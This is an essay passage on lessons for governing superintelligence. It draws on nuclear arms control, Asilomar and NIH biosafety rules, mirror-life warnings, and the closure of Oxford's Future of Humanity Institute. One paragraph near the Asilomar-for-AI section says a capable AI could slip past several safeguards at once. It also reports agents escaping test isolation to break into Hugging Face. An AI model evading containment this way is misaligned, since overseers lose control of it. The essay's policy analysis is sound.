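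The Franck committee's plan relied on counting uranium, but anyone can copy software, and the same program may be harmless or dangerous depending on its use. Some researchers therefore propose counting the advanced chips that companies use to train large models. In work that Hatz reviews, Baker argues that careful preparation could make the problem about as manageable as it is in nuclear treaties. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that controls on chips do little once someone has stolen or released a trained model. Universities could follow the nuclear example most directly in this work on detection, because Princeton's physicists worked on detecting warheads without owning any.

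Scientists' influence on government has always been uncertain. In 1944 Niels Bohr, then one of the most famous living scientists, persuaded Roosevelt to consider sharing the secret of the bomb with the Soviet Union, but Churchill rejected the idea at once. *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the failed attempts at international control between 1944 and 1951, concludes that technical experts can be very important but need to be "politically savvy". Physicists in the 1940s were nearly the only people who understood the bomb, whereas AI companies today can offer ministers their own experts, who have seen the newest models.

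### Whether the analogy is worth keeping

The critics Hatz cites, including Kaushik, Stewart, and Klyman and Piliero, think these differences make nuclear institutions a poor model for AI. Many especially object to copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful even if nobody copies the institutions, because it provides lessons from failed plans and concepts such as deterrence, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

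The second use is the most convincing. Ord noticed that Soviet spies penetrated even Los Alamos, and concluded that a leading AI project could not count on a long lead at the end to work on safety. If he is right, somebody has to do that work early, and universities can do it before there is a machine to steal. The third use is weaker, since a plan that Bohr's generation took seriously may still be a bad one. Hatz's sample is also skewed towards the analogy, because it includes only works that draw detailed lessons from nuclear history, and someone who rejects the comparison has little reason to write such a work.

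*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends the nuclear comparison for military AI, partly because the risks are of a similar scale and partly because AI researchers already know the ideas, though it accepts that no analogy is perfect. Familiarity makes an argument easier to explain but not more likely to be true. Deterrence applies fairly well to two armies with AI weapons but poorly to losing control of a superintelligence, because a threat to retaliate works only on an opponent that can understand it and has something to lose. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would meet those conditions.

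According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that nuclear history is a single case, in which luck and a few personalities may have strongly influenced the outcome. Biology offers a second case, which includes the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists discussed limits on their own experiments.

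## What universities did about dangerous biology, and how far it carries over

In the 1970s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, paid for much of biologists' work and could therefore make most of the field follow the same safety rules. The Chicago physicists had no funder with that power, and AI researchers still don't. In July 1974 some of the leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments voluntarily, and less than two years later NIH had made safety rules a condition of its grants.

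### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1974 they could put a frog's DNA into a bacterium, which copied it as it multiplied. They usually used *E. coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease, so a harmful new combination might spread the same way.

After scientists at a 1973 conference raised the problem, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment in a letter published that July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They also asked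 NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. Time's *Doomsday* compares the pause with the physicists' failed attempt in 1939 to stop publishing on fission. Berg's group had some advantages over Szilard. Four of the eleven who signed had done experiments that the letter cites, so they were clearly giving something up themselves. The group also asked for a delay of months in peacetime, and a laboratory that ignored the request would have gained a publication rather than a weapon.

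### Matching containment to hazard

About 150 scientists and a few lawyers attended the international meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the research could resume as long as the containment matched the estimated risk.

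They described four levels of containment. At the lowest, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks and showered whenever they left. The meeting's most original contribution was adding biological barriers. Scientists would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and carry the new DNA on molecules that could not easily move to other hosts.

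Two barriers are much better than one if they fail independently. If a bacterium escapes from the laboratory in one experiment in 1,000, and an escaped bacterium has a one in a million chance of establishing itself outside, both will happen in one experiment in a billion. The second figure was harder to know, so Berg and colleagues wanted researchers to test the weakened strains rigorously before relying on them. They also noted that molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive in nature and would need help from people who did.

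The matching principle also implies that some experiments should not happen. Suppose a laboratory accepts a one in 1,000 chance of releasing an organism that would kill at most ten people, which is at most 0.01 expected deaths. To stay within that limit with an organism that could kill eight billion people, the chance of release would have to be below about one in 800 billion, and no laboratory could show that it was that safe. The scientists at Asilomar were worried about much smaller disasters, but they deferred some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous organisms, because no existing containment was good enough.

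For everything else, they planned to start with strict rules and relax them as they learned more. This was sensible because they could study the hazard in small steps, and an early mistake would probably not kill everyone. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, reports that nobody has linked any public health crisis to recombinant DNA research in the fifty years since. That is reassuring about the research, but it makes Asilomar a poor test of whether the method would work against a hazard as bad as people had feared.

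### Rules attached to grants

NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. The Press' *One city's concern* (1977) explains that at first they covered NIH's own scientists and university scientists with federal support, but not industry.

NIH's guidelines, *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, require an institution that receives NIH support for this kind of research to apply them to all of it, whoever provides the money. If it doesn't, NIH can suspend or end its grants for such work. If a university has $100 million of these grants and a professor with $2 million from a private donor ignores the rules, the university could lose fifty times what the donor gave. Its administrators therefore have a strong reason to police the professor themselves.

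They do this through an institutional biosafety committee, which every such institution must have. The committee reviews experiments and checks that the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. Since June 2025 institutions have had to publish their committees' minutes. Committee members may be reluctant to refuse a well-known colleague, and published minutes give outsiders at least some chance to notice if a committee approves everything.

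In a draft policy released in August 2026, NIH (2026) proposes that its rules cover natural disease agents and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms, but no longer cover plants. Institutions would have to post every accident report on a public website, including minor ones that they need not send to NIH. A single committee member could approve some kinds of low-risk work. The public can comment until 19 October 2026. The rules will remain a condition of NIH funding whatever the final details.

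### Harvard's laboratory and the citizens' board

Harvard planned to convert part of its biology building for recombinant DNA work at P3, the third of four containment levels. *Rosovsky Approves DNA Research Lab*, a report from June 1976, says that a committee of Harvard scientists found the building could safely house the laboratory, and another committee approved the experiments. Francis Pipkin, who chaired the second committee, said, "There is no evidence from which to decide," and saw no reason to think the work was "ultra-dangerous". Price's principle would instead put the burden of proof on those who wanted to do the work.

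Some Harvard biologists objected, and Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed the university, took up their cause. The city council held its first hearing on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, a film of the hearings, Vellucci tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people there did not understand scientists' abbreviations. Councillors asked whether the risk was zero, and the scientists answered with probabilities, which did little to calm anyone.

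On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels, which it later extended by three months. In Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), a group of radical critics in Boston complained that Harvard's representatives had chosen the speakers on both sides. The critics also thought the council had stopped the wrong experiments. Research at the lower levels continued with almost no physical barriers, based on a ranking of hazards that nobody had tested by experiment.

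The council also wanted a board to review the research, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), he rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the question had arisen from disagreement among scientists and he doubted he could find experts without fixed opinions. He appointed local residents instead, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. They could hire consultants and ask for reports from Harvard's and MIT's safety committees.

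The board met twice a week for about four months and heard both sides. It recommended allowing the research at P3 under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. According to Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, the main safeguard was that P3 experiments had to use specially weakened bacteria. Daniel Hayes, by then the board's chairman, said this requirement added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's sober judgement. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, was also impressed, though he thought the safeguards would have been enough for more dangerous work.

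Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* describes how Vellucci tried once more for a complete ban, lost, and then joined a unanimous vote for the board's proposals. The council also created a permanent committee to oversee the research. The committee still exists, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits from the city. The permit system seems to have attracted companies because they knew what the city expected.

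The board's members were independent, but they could also draw on existing work, including the NIH guidelines and a University of Michigan study from which they took the rule about weakened bacteria. A similar board could review a university's decision to work with an AI company, but it would find far less agreement about which safeguards are effective. Its authority would also end at the city limits. When Vellucci proposed his ban, the councillor Barbara Ackerman warned that scientists would work "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. An AI company can likewise train its models in another state or country.

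### What Asilomar left out

Berg and colleagues wrote about accidents and did not mention that someone might deliberately use the new techniques to do harm. Containment does not prevent deliberate misuse, because a secure laboratory is also a good place to make a weapon. The Boston critics wanted the pause to cover biological warfare research as well. They had a point, since the Soviet Union was then expanding a large secret biological weapons programme despite signing a treaty against such weapons in 1972.

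The other main criticism is that scientists framed the question themselves, asking how to do the research safely, which assumes that they should do it. In *Dealing With Experts*, a later essay in the same radical magazine, Park and Thacher (1977) questioned how neutral experts could be about research on which their careers depended. This was a fair criticism, although the same experts had noticed the danger and stopped their own work before anyone made them. They were good at recognising possible accidents in their laboratories, but much less interested in what governments or companies might do with the results.

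Two university groups later concentrated on the subjects that Asilomar had neglected. In 1990 Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson, of the University of Sussex, founded the Harvard Sussex Program to study chemical and biological weapons and support the treaties against them. Meselson's best-known investigation was of a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that the Soviet government had blamed on contaminated meat. His team visited in 1992 and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory on the same day, which showed that the anthrax had come from there. Academics can do work like this without owning any weapons, but they need access to the place and the witnesses, and in this case they had to wait thirteen years for it.

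D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a centre at Johns Hopkins University in 1998 for civilian defence against biological attacks. Now called the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, it also covers natural epidemics and accidents. In 2001 it helped to run an exercise in which senior American politicians and officials responded to an imaginary smallpox attack and found that they would soon run out of vaccine. Health departments can use such research even if no attack ever comes, whereas a centre that studies only superintelligence has no similar everyday users.

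### The altered influenza viruses

In 2011 the public learned that two university teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic. Critics thought the research itself might start one, through an accident or by publishing instructions that others could follow.

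An American government advisory board first asked the journals to leave out important details, then supported publication after seeing revised papers. The journals published both in 2012. Influenza researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such work for sixty days, but the pause lasted about a year. Unlike the 1974 pause, it began after the controversial experiments had been done. Both teams had worked in high-containment laboratories, but a committee that checks containment may not be equipped to judge whether a result is worth having or safe to publish.

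The risk of an accident grows with the number of laboratories. Suppose each laboratory has a one in 500 chance of an escape in any year. If ten laboratories work for ten years, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. No committee would have been responsible for that total, since each would have approved only a small part of it.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, goes much further than the several policies before it. It forbids federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. Researchers must first declare in writing whether their project might fall under the ban. If it might, their institution assesses it, and a single national body then advises the funding agency. Anyone who fails to report such research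 can lose federal life sciences money for up to five years. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project falls outside the ban. Even at that rate, a researcher who made three false declarations would have a 42 per cent chance of avoiding an audit on all of them.

Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the new U.S. restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy also shows the limits of controlling research through grants. The government acknowledges that it would need new laws to stop privately funded work. The policy exempts most research done only on computers, even if scientists use it to design new organisms, but the restrictions apply once someone seeks federal money to make those organisms.

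### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Nearly all life uses the same form of each. Scientists can already make some of the opposite forms, which may be useful as drugs because the body is slow to break them down. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be a whole living cell made of these opposite forms.

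In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes their argument and the 299-page technical report behind it. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape all of these and spread through people, animals and plants. It would find less food than ordinary bacteria do, but the scientists thought a sufficiently robust one might still survive. They estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

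The scientists who warned about mirror life could be wrong about the danger. British government advisers have pointed out that mirror molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. But the scientists were well placed to give a warning, because several had previously seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal and changed their minds after examining the evidence. They also said they would reconsider if convincing evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. Supporters of the "Pandora's box" concern about superintelligent machines should have to make the same commitment about their own claim. The synthetic biologist John Glass also wrote that building a mirror cell would open Pandora's box, in an article quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*.

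Funders soon responded. The US National Science Foundation had made two grants linked to mirror life in 2019, but by August 2025 the Sloan Foundation had said it would not support attempts to create mirror organisms. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports doubt that anyone was still actively trying. Institutions including the University of Manchester and the Institut Pasteur held meetings or talks on the risks. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. The US policy of July 2026 included the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban, in a footnote.

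The approach to mirror life differs from Asilomar's. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that adjusting the rules as people learn would give little protection, because there would be few early warnings and the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. The hazard is also so large that the only way to match containment to it is not to make the organism.

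Mirror life is the closest biological parallel to Price's concern, but two things make it much easier to stop. First, scientists can draw a fairly clear line between mirror molecules and a mirror cell that reproduces. A United Nations advisory board considers the molecules low risk, according to the United Nations University (UNU). Nobody has found an equally clear line between today's AI models and a superintelligence. Second, scientists give up little by stopping short of that line, because mirror molecules offer most of the expected medical benefits. AI companies, by contrast, expect each more capable model to earn them more money.

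### Asilomar for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, company leaders and academics to Asilomar, a place it had chosen deliberately. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants. One was to place strict safety measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number, the process I. J. Good described. Another was that teams building AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

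The 2017 organisers borrowed the location and the idea that the people developing a technology should agree on its limits. They produced nothing like the four levels of containment. An inspector can see whether a laboratory has an airlock, but the 2017 principles did not define corner-cutting, assign anyone to check for it, or identify any experiments to defer. Because each principle needed 90 per cent support from a group of competitors, the ones adopted were probably those that each competitor thought they already followed.

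In March 2023 the institute published an appeal that was closer to the 1974 letter. It called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Thousands of people signed, including Stuart Russell, but no leading company announced that it would comply. The appeal asked companies to delay products while their rivals might carry on, whereas Berg's group had mostly been asking academics to delay publications.

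Later that year Anthropic published a policy with numbered safety levels, modelled loosely on those for biological laboratories, under which more dangerous models would need stronger safeguards. This improves on general principles because outsiders can compare what the company does with what it promised. But the company wrote the levels and could change them, whereas a university can't rewrite NIH's rules.

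The calculation behind two barriers also carries over badly. It multiplies their failure rates, which is reasonable for weakened bacteria behind locked doors because the two barriers fail for different reasons and bacteria do not look for gaps. A capable AI system might find a way around several safeguards at once, so the same calculation could make the combination look far safer than it is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated in a test.

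About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. The agenda included biological weapons, the most obvious omission in 1975, as well as the use of AI in biology and organisms that ordinary containment might not hold. The participants had no power over companies, however.

AI has no funder that its researchers cannot do without. Governments could attach safety conditions to their AI grants, and universities would obey them, but few academics work on frontier models, so the rules would fall mainly on the people least able to build a superintelligence. The companies' investors could impose conditions, though most of them want the products. Controls on advanced chips might work better, but a government would have to impose those by law. Universities could still help design the conditions and check whether companies meet them, as biosafety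 committees do for laboratories.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biology | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Scientists proposed controls weeks before the first use; arms control became an academic subject around 1960 | Scientists paused recombinant DNA work before any known harm, and warned about mirror bacteria at least a decade before anyone was likely to make one | University centres opened from 2005, before anyone knew how to build one |
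| Ownership | Governments | Mainly universities and public laboratories at first, then companies too | Companies |
| Evidence of hazard | Explosions and their victims | Experiments and experience for recombinant DNA; inference from known biology for mirror bacteria | Theoretical arguments, and incidents with much weaker systems |
| Means of enforcement | Treaties, inspections and control of uranium | Conditions on grants, local committees and some laws | Mostly companies' own commitments, with some laws |
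| Universities' role | Helped to build the bomb, then studied how to control it | Did the research and ran the committees that checked it | Study the danger, mostly without access to the leading systems |

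## Whether universities can host and fund such centres

Donors to the study of superintelligence have had much less power over universities than the National Institutes of Health has. The Future of Humanity Institute brought Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy its largest donation up to then, but the university closed the institute with much of the money unspent.

### From the largest grant to closure

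Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff, as well as interns and visitors, and Sandberg recalls desks "crammed into every conceivable space". In 2014 it had spent about £58,000 per member of staff. At that rate 40 staff would cost £2.3 million a year, so the 2018 grant alone could have supported them for more than five years.

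But the institute could not appoint anyone without the faculty. Sandberg says the faculty had too little administrative capacity to fill all the posts the grant could have paid for, and from 2020 it froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Ough found that the faculty occasionally allowed exceptions after negotiation. These did not make up for the departures. The governance programme left in 2021, and by June 2022 the institute had only as many people as in 2017. In 2022 the staff also lost the ability to update their own website.

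In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website. The institute had also used short contracts to part with researchers who did not suit it. Lewis Hammond, who worked on AI there, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker asked him to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

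### The staff's account

Former staff mostly blame bureaucracy. They invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. At five minutes an email, this comes to nearly 26 hours. The case was presumably extreme, since they named a unit after it.

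Some of the delays affected the research itself. Jan Kulveit had led a successful project to forecast the first wave of Covid, and a donor offered money to extend it worldwide. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to spend it on outside software engineers, and the extension never happened. Sandberg adds that the institute could rarely appoint a senior researcher whose discipline belonged to another faculty, a serious handicap for a group meant to combine disciplines.

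In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough reports that every former employee he spoke to believed the freezes were meant to stifle their work. Several thought relations had worsened when the faculty got a new chair in 2018. The chair declined to comment. The former employees saw the effects of the freezes first-hand but were guessing at the motive.

Administrative workload may have been another cause. If 40 people have contracts of two or three years, between 13 and 20 contracts run out every year, and each person must be renewed or replaced. Bostrom told Ough that philosophers at Oxford were used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and then hiring a successor 40 years later. He meant this as a criticism, but it also explains why a faculty with few administrators might have struggled to run his institute even if everybody there had liked it.

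The faculty and the institute also valued different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". A faculty that judges research by citations and journal prestige will not see why it should rearrange its administration for such ideas.

### What the institute did wrong

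Sandberg concedes that the staff did not put enough effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. Several times they misjudged how people elsewhere in the university would interpret a message. He also thinks they kept working informally for too long as the institute grew, and "somewhat failed" to replace this with a better way of working.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped manage the institute until 2015, is more critical. In a passage that Ough quotes, he wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him monthly and found that the institute could do nearly everything it wanted, though sometimes only by following a procedure it had been ignoring. He left before the worst years, and he accepts that hostility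 may later have become too entrenched for this approach to work. But his experience suggests that at least some of the conflict was avoidable.

Each offence was trivial. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook, travelled without risk assessments, and once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. None of this would justify closing an institute, but an administrator who has to fix the same group's mistakes every month is unlikely to do it favours.

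Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who ran the institute's scheme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. He wrote to Bostrom and shared the letter with staff and some allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he delegated badly, communicated too little and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

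What Cotton-Barratt criticised is hard to separate from what made the institute productive. Bostrom protected his time so carefully that one assistant knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. This probably helped him write *Superintelligence*, but it meant somebody else needed the authority to deal with the faculty on his behalf. Senior staff discussed appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, or leaving the university. They were reluctant to leave because they valued Oxford's name, and they suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics.

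### What Oxford has said

Oxford has said very little about the closure. *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a spokesperson who called it a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. In a different statement, the university told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers "the best structures" for its research. Neither statement gives a reason for the closure. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the same statement it had given the Oxford Times.

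Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. He asked whether his old email had played any part, and the university said it had not. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted this.

Bostrom's racist email became public in January 2023. The university suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues. Staff who asked about the institute's future got no answer, because the university would discuss it only with Bostrom, the director. In August a representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he went back to work. Within months, the faculty decided not to renew the staff's contracts.

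The email could not have caused the freezes, which began more than two years before it became public. It could have affected the final decision, since the faculty may have been less willing to rescue an institute whose director was attracting bad publicity. The denial that Bostrom reports is some evidence against this, although a university would have had good legal reasons to deny it even if it were true.

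It also seems unlikely that the philosophers simply objected to the subject. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, which promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. This suggests the faculty wanted work on the future of AI done by different people or in a different style. The only reason for the closure that anyone attributes to the university itself is limited administrative capacity. This is plausible but incomplete, because the institute had money that could have paid for more administrators, and nobody has explained why the faculty did not use it to hire them.

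Without the faculty's own account, outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gave to workload, personal friction, academic standards or reputation. Many of the institute's staff had foreseen administrative trouble, though they did not prevent it. In a 2019 exercise that Ough describes, staff listed threats to the institute's existence, and many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze.

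### Oxford's second institute

The Global Priorities Institute, which has since closed, is a useful comparison. It opened in 2018 in the same faculty as Bostrom's institute, later shared a building with it, and had some of the same funders. Its researchers asked how people can do the most good. Vivalt, in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, credits her predecessor, Hilary Greaves, with building a community of academic philosophers and economists around such questions. The institute's researchers published in peer-reviewed journals, a kind of output the faculty understood, and it kept recruiting when Bostrom's institute could not.

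Ough therefore cited the Global Priorities Institute as proof that a similar institute could survive in the faculty. But its website now gives its dates as 2018–2025. The reason for the closure is not clear from the dates alone, as the institute may have run out of money, lost key people or decided that its work was done. Better manners and more conventional papers might have prevented the freeze on Bostrom's institute, but the closure weakens the idea that they would have been enough to give it a long future at Oxford.

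The second institute, the Global Priorities Institute, had also begun to study superintelligence before it closed. Its research agenda *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* describes AI as a new area for its staff and lists human extinction and loss of control among the subjects. Some people from both institutes, including Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, now study the transition to superintelligence at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that is independent of the university.

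### Cambridge and Berkeley

The surviving centres spread their dependence on any one host or director more widely than Bostrom's institute did. The table compares their positions.

| Centre | Place in the university | Largest known funding | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy (2018) | Closed in 2024 |
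| Global Priorities Institute | Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy | Private donors, some shared with the Future of Humanity Institute | Closed in 2025 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity | About £1.8 million from the Templeton World Charity Foundation (2015–2018) | One of three centres in a shared institute |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity | £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust | Ten years old in October 2026 |
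| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Berkeley AI Research Lab | About $17.7 million from Open Philanthropy (grants from 2016 to 2021) | Active, with its latest large grant due to end |

At Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh never had Bostrom's freedom. He was not a professor when he became the risk centre's executive director, and he had to carry out plans he shared with a board of senior academics, most of whom worked in other fields. He found this frustrating and considered resigning in 2015. The arrangement may have made the research less distinctive, but it gave several professors with secure posts elsewhere in the university a stake in the centre. At Oxford, by contrast, nobody else could speak for Bostrom's institute when the university suspended him.

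The shared institute that Cambridge created in 2023 gives its centres a home designed for such work. The centres can also share the cost of administrators, which could reduce the problem that Oxford is said to have had. But a director above the centres now has to choose between them when money or posts are scarce.

Berkeley's centre has the strongest position. Its professors hold ordinary university posts, so they would keep their jobs if every donor left, whereas Bostrom's salary once depended on a grant. Berkeley's computer scientists also know how to hire doctoral students in AI, because they already do it every year.

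That protects the people better than it protects the centre. Open Philanthropy's last large grant to Berkeley was due to end in 2026, and a ten-year award that began when the Leverhulme centre opened would have run out in October 2026. Both centres could stay open past these dates, because universities can often get extra time to spend what is left and donors may renew. But both are now at the stage when Bostrom's institute was most vulnerable, when people on fixed-term contracts must decide whether to wait for the next grant.

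An endowment would remove that worry, but it would support far fewer people. If Open Philanthropy had given its £13.3 million as an endowment and Oxford had spent 4 per cent of it a year, the annual income would have been £532,000. At the institute's 2014 costs, that would support nine people indefinitely, whereas spending the whole grant would support 40 people for less than six years. A donor who expects superintelligence soon will naturally prefer to fund the larger group for the shorter time.

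### Who pays

Bostrom's institute had a more varied income when it had less money. Sandberg calculates that 60 per cent of its income between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. The sums he lists total about £4.2 million, excluding the European grants. Open Philanthropy's two grants were worth three and a half times that total.

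EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists over $20 million in funding for the institute from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, and nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Open Philanthropy also supplied about 85 per cent of the roughly $20.7 million in publicly known grants and gifts to Berkeley's centre from its early years to 2022. Cambridge's risk centre depended less on a single source. Its four largest early projects brought in £3.9 million, of which the Templeton foundation gave a little under half. Tallinn's start-up gift to the centre was tiny by comparison.

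Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their money has also supported the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and part of an American government research programme. *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's article on the closure, discloses that it receives money from the same source. The article is critical of Bostrom, so there is no sign that the funding softened it.

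Depending on one donor is risky even if the donor never interferes. If each donor has a one in five chance of leaving when a grant ends, a centre with one donor has the same chance of losing all its funding. With four equal donors who decide independently, the chance of losing all four falls to one in 625, though the chance of losing at least one rises to 59 per cent. Having several donors therefore makes cuts more frequent but smaller, and a director can plan for them.

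But the calculation fails if the donors start and stop giving at the same time, and in this field they often know the same people and read the same arguments. In the summer of 2022, many people from the Oxford institute's building travelled to the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was planning to give enormous sums to work on humanity's long-term future. He looked like the second major donor the field needed. FTX collapsed that autumn, and it emerged that he had defrauded its customers.

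Organisations that had been promised FTX money lost it, and some that had already received it faced demands to give it back. People also began to associate Bankman-Fried's fraud with effective altruism, including groups he had never funded. The faculty's ban on fundraising may have accidentally kept Bostrom's institute from taking a large grant that it would later have had to return. The collapse left the field more dependent on its remaining donors, above all Moskovitz and Tuna.

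A donor's reputation can also change long after the gift. According to Cherwell, Elon Musk gave £1 million towards AI research in 2015. The Oxford Times describes the gift as part of an international grant programme, and it was a small fraction of the institute's income. Nine years later, the Guardian called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" in its headline about the institute's closure.

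### Whether donors affect the findings

Funders influenced what the Oxford institute studied. Amlin gave it £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to find out whether insurers who all relied on the same imperfect catastrophe models might fail together, a subject the institute would probably never have taken up otherwise. The researchers produced a method for scoring this risk in 2015. Sandberg thinks the work was useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute later handed it on.

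The staff had more freedom over their topics once they depended mainly on one donor. Open Philanthropy's grant came without such restrictions, and Sandberg says it let them expand in whatever ways they thought would make the most difference. He also describes the foundation as "aligned" with their mission, which suggests that it may have influenced the research through its choice of whom to fund. If a donor chooses people who already believe that superintelligence is dangerous, the field will have too few sceptics, even if every researcher is honest and the donor never tells them what to conclude.

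No published study seems to have tested whether funding changed these centres' findings. This would be difficult to test, because differences between people with and without grants from Open Philanthropy would mostly reflect whom it chose to fund. A better study would compare applicants ranked just above the donor's cut-off with those just below it, and see whether their published views diverged over the next few years. Even that would miss people who never applied and papers that researchers abandoned for fear of losing support.

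Individual cases give mixed evidence about whether the centres are impartial. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field from inside the Oxford and Cambridge centres, so dissent was possible, though by Cremer's account they suffered for it. The Global Priorities Institute's AI agenda says its staff were "just as interested" in a careful case against catastrophic risk as in one for it. It also lists a 2022 paper by David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at the institute and doubts that improvements in machines would lead to the intelligence explosion I. J. Good predicted. The institute would not have employed Thorstad if it merely repeated its donors' views, though employing one sceptic does not prove that it is impartial.

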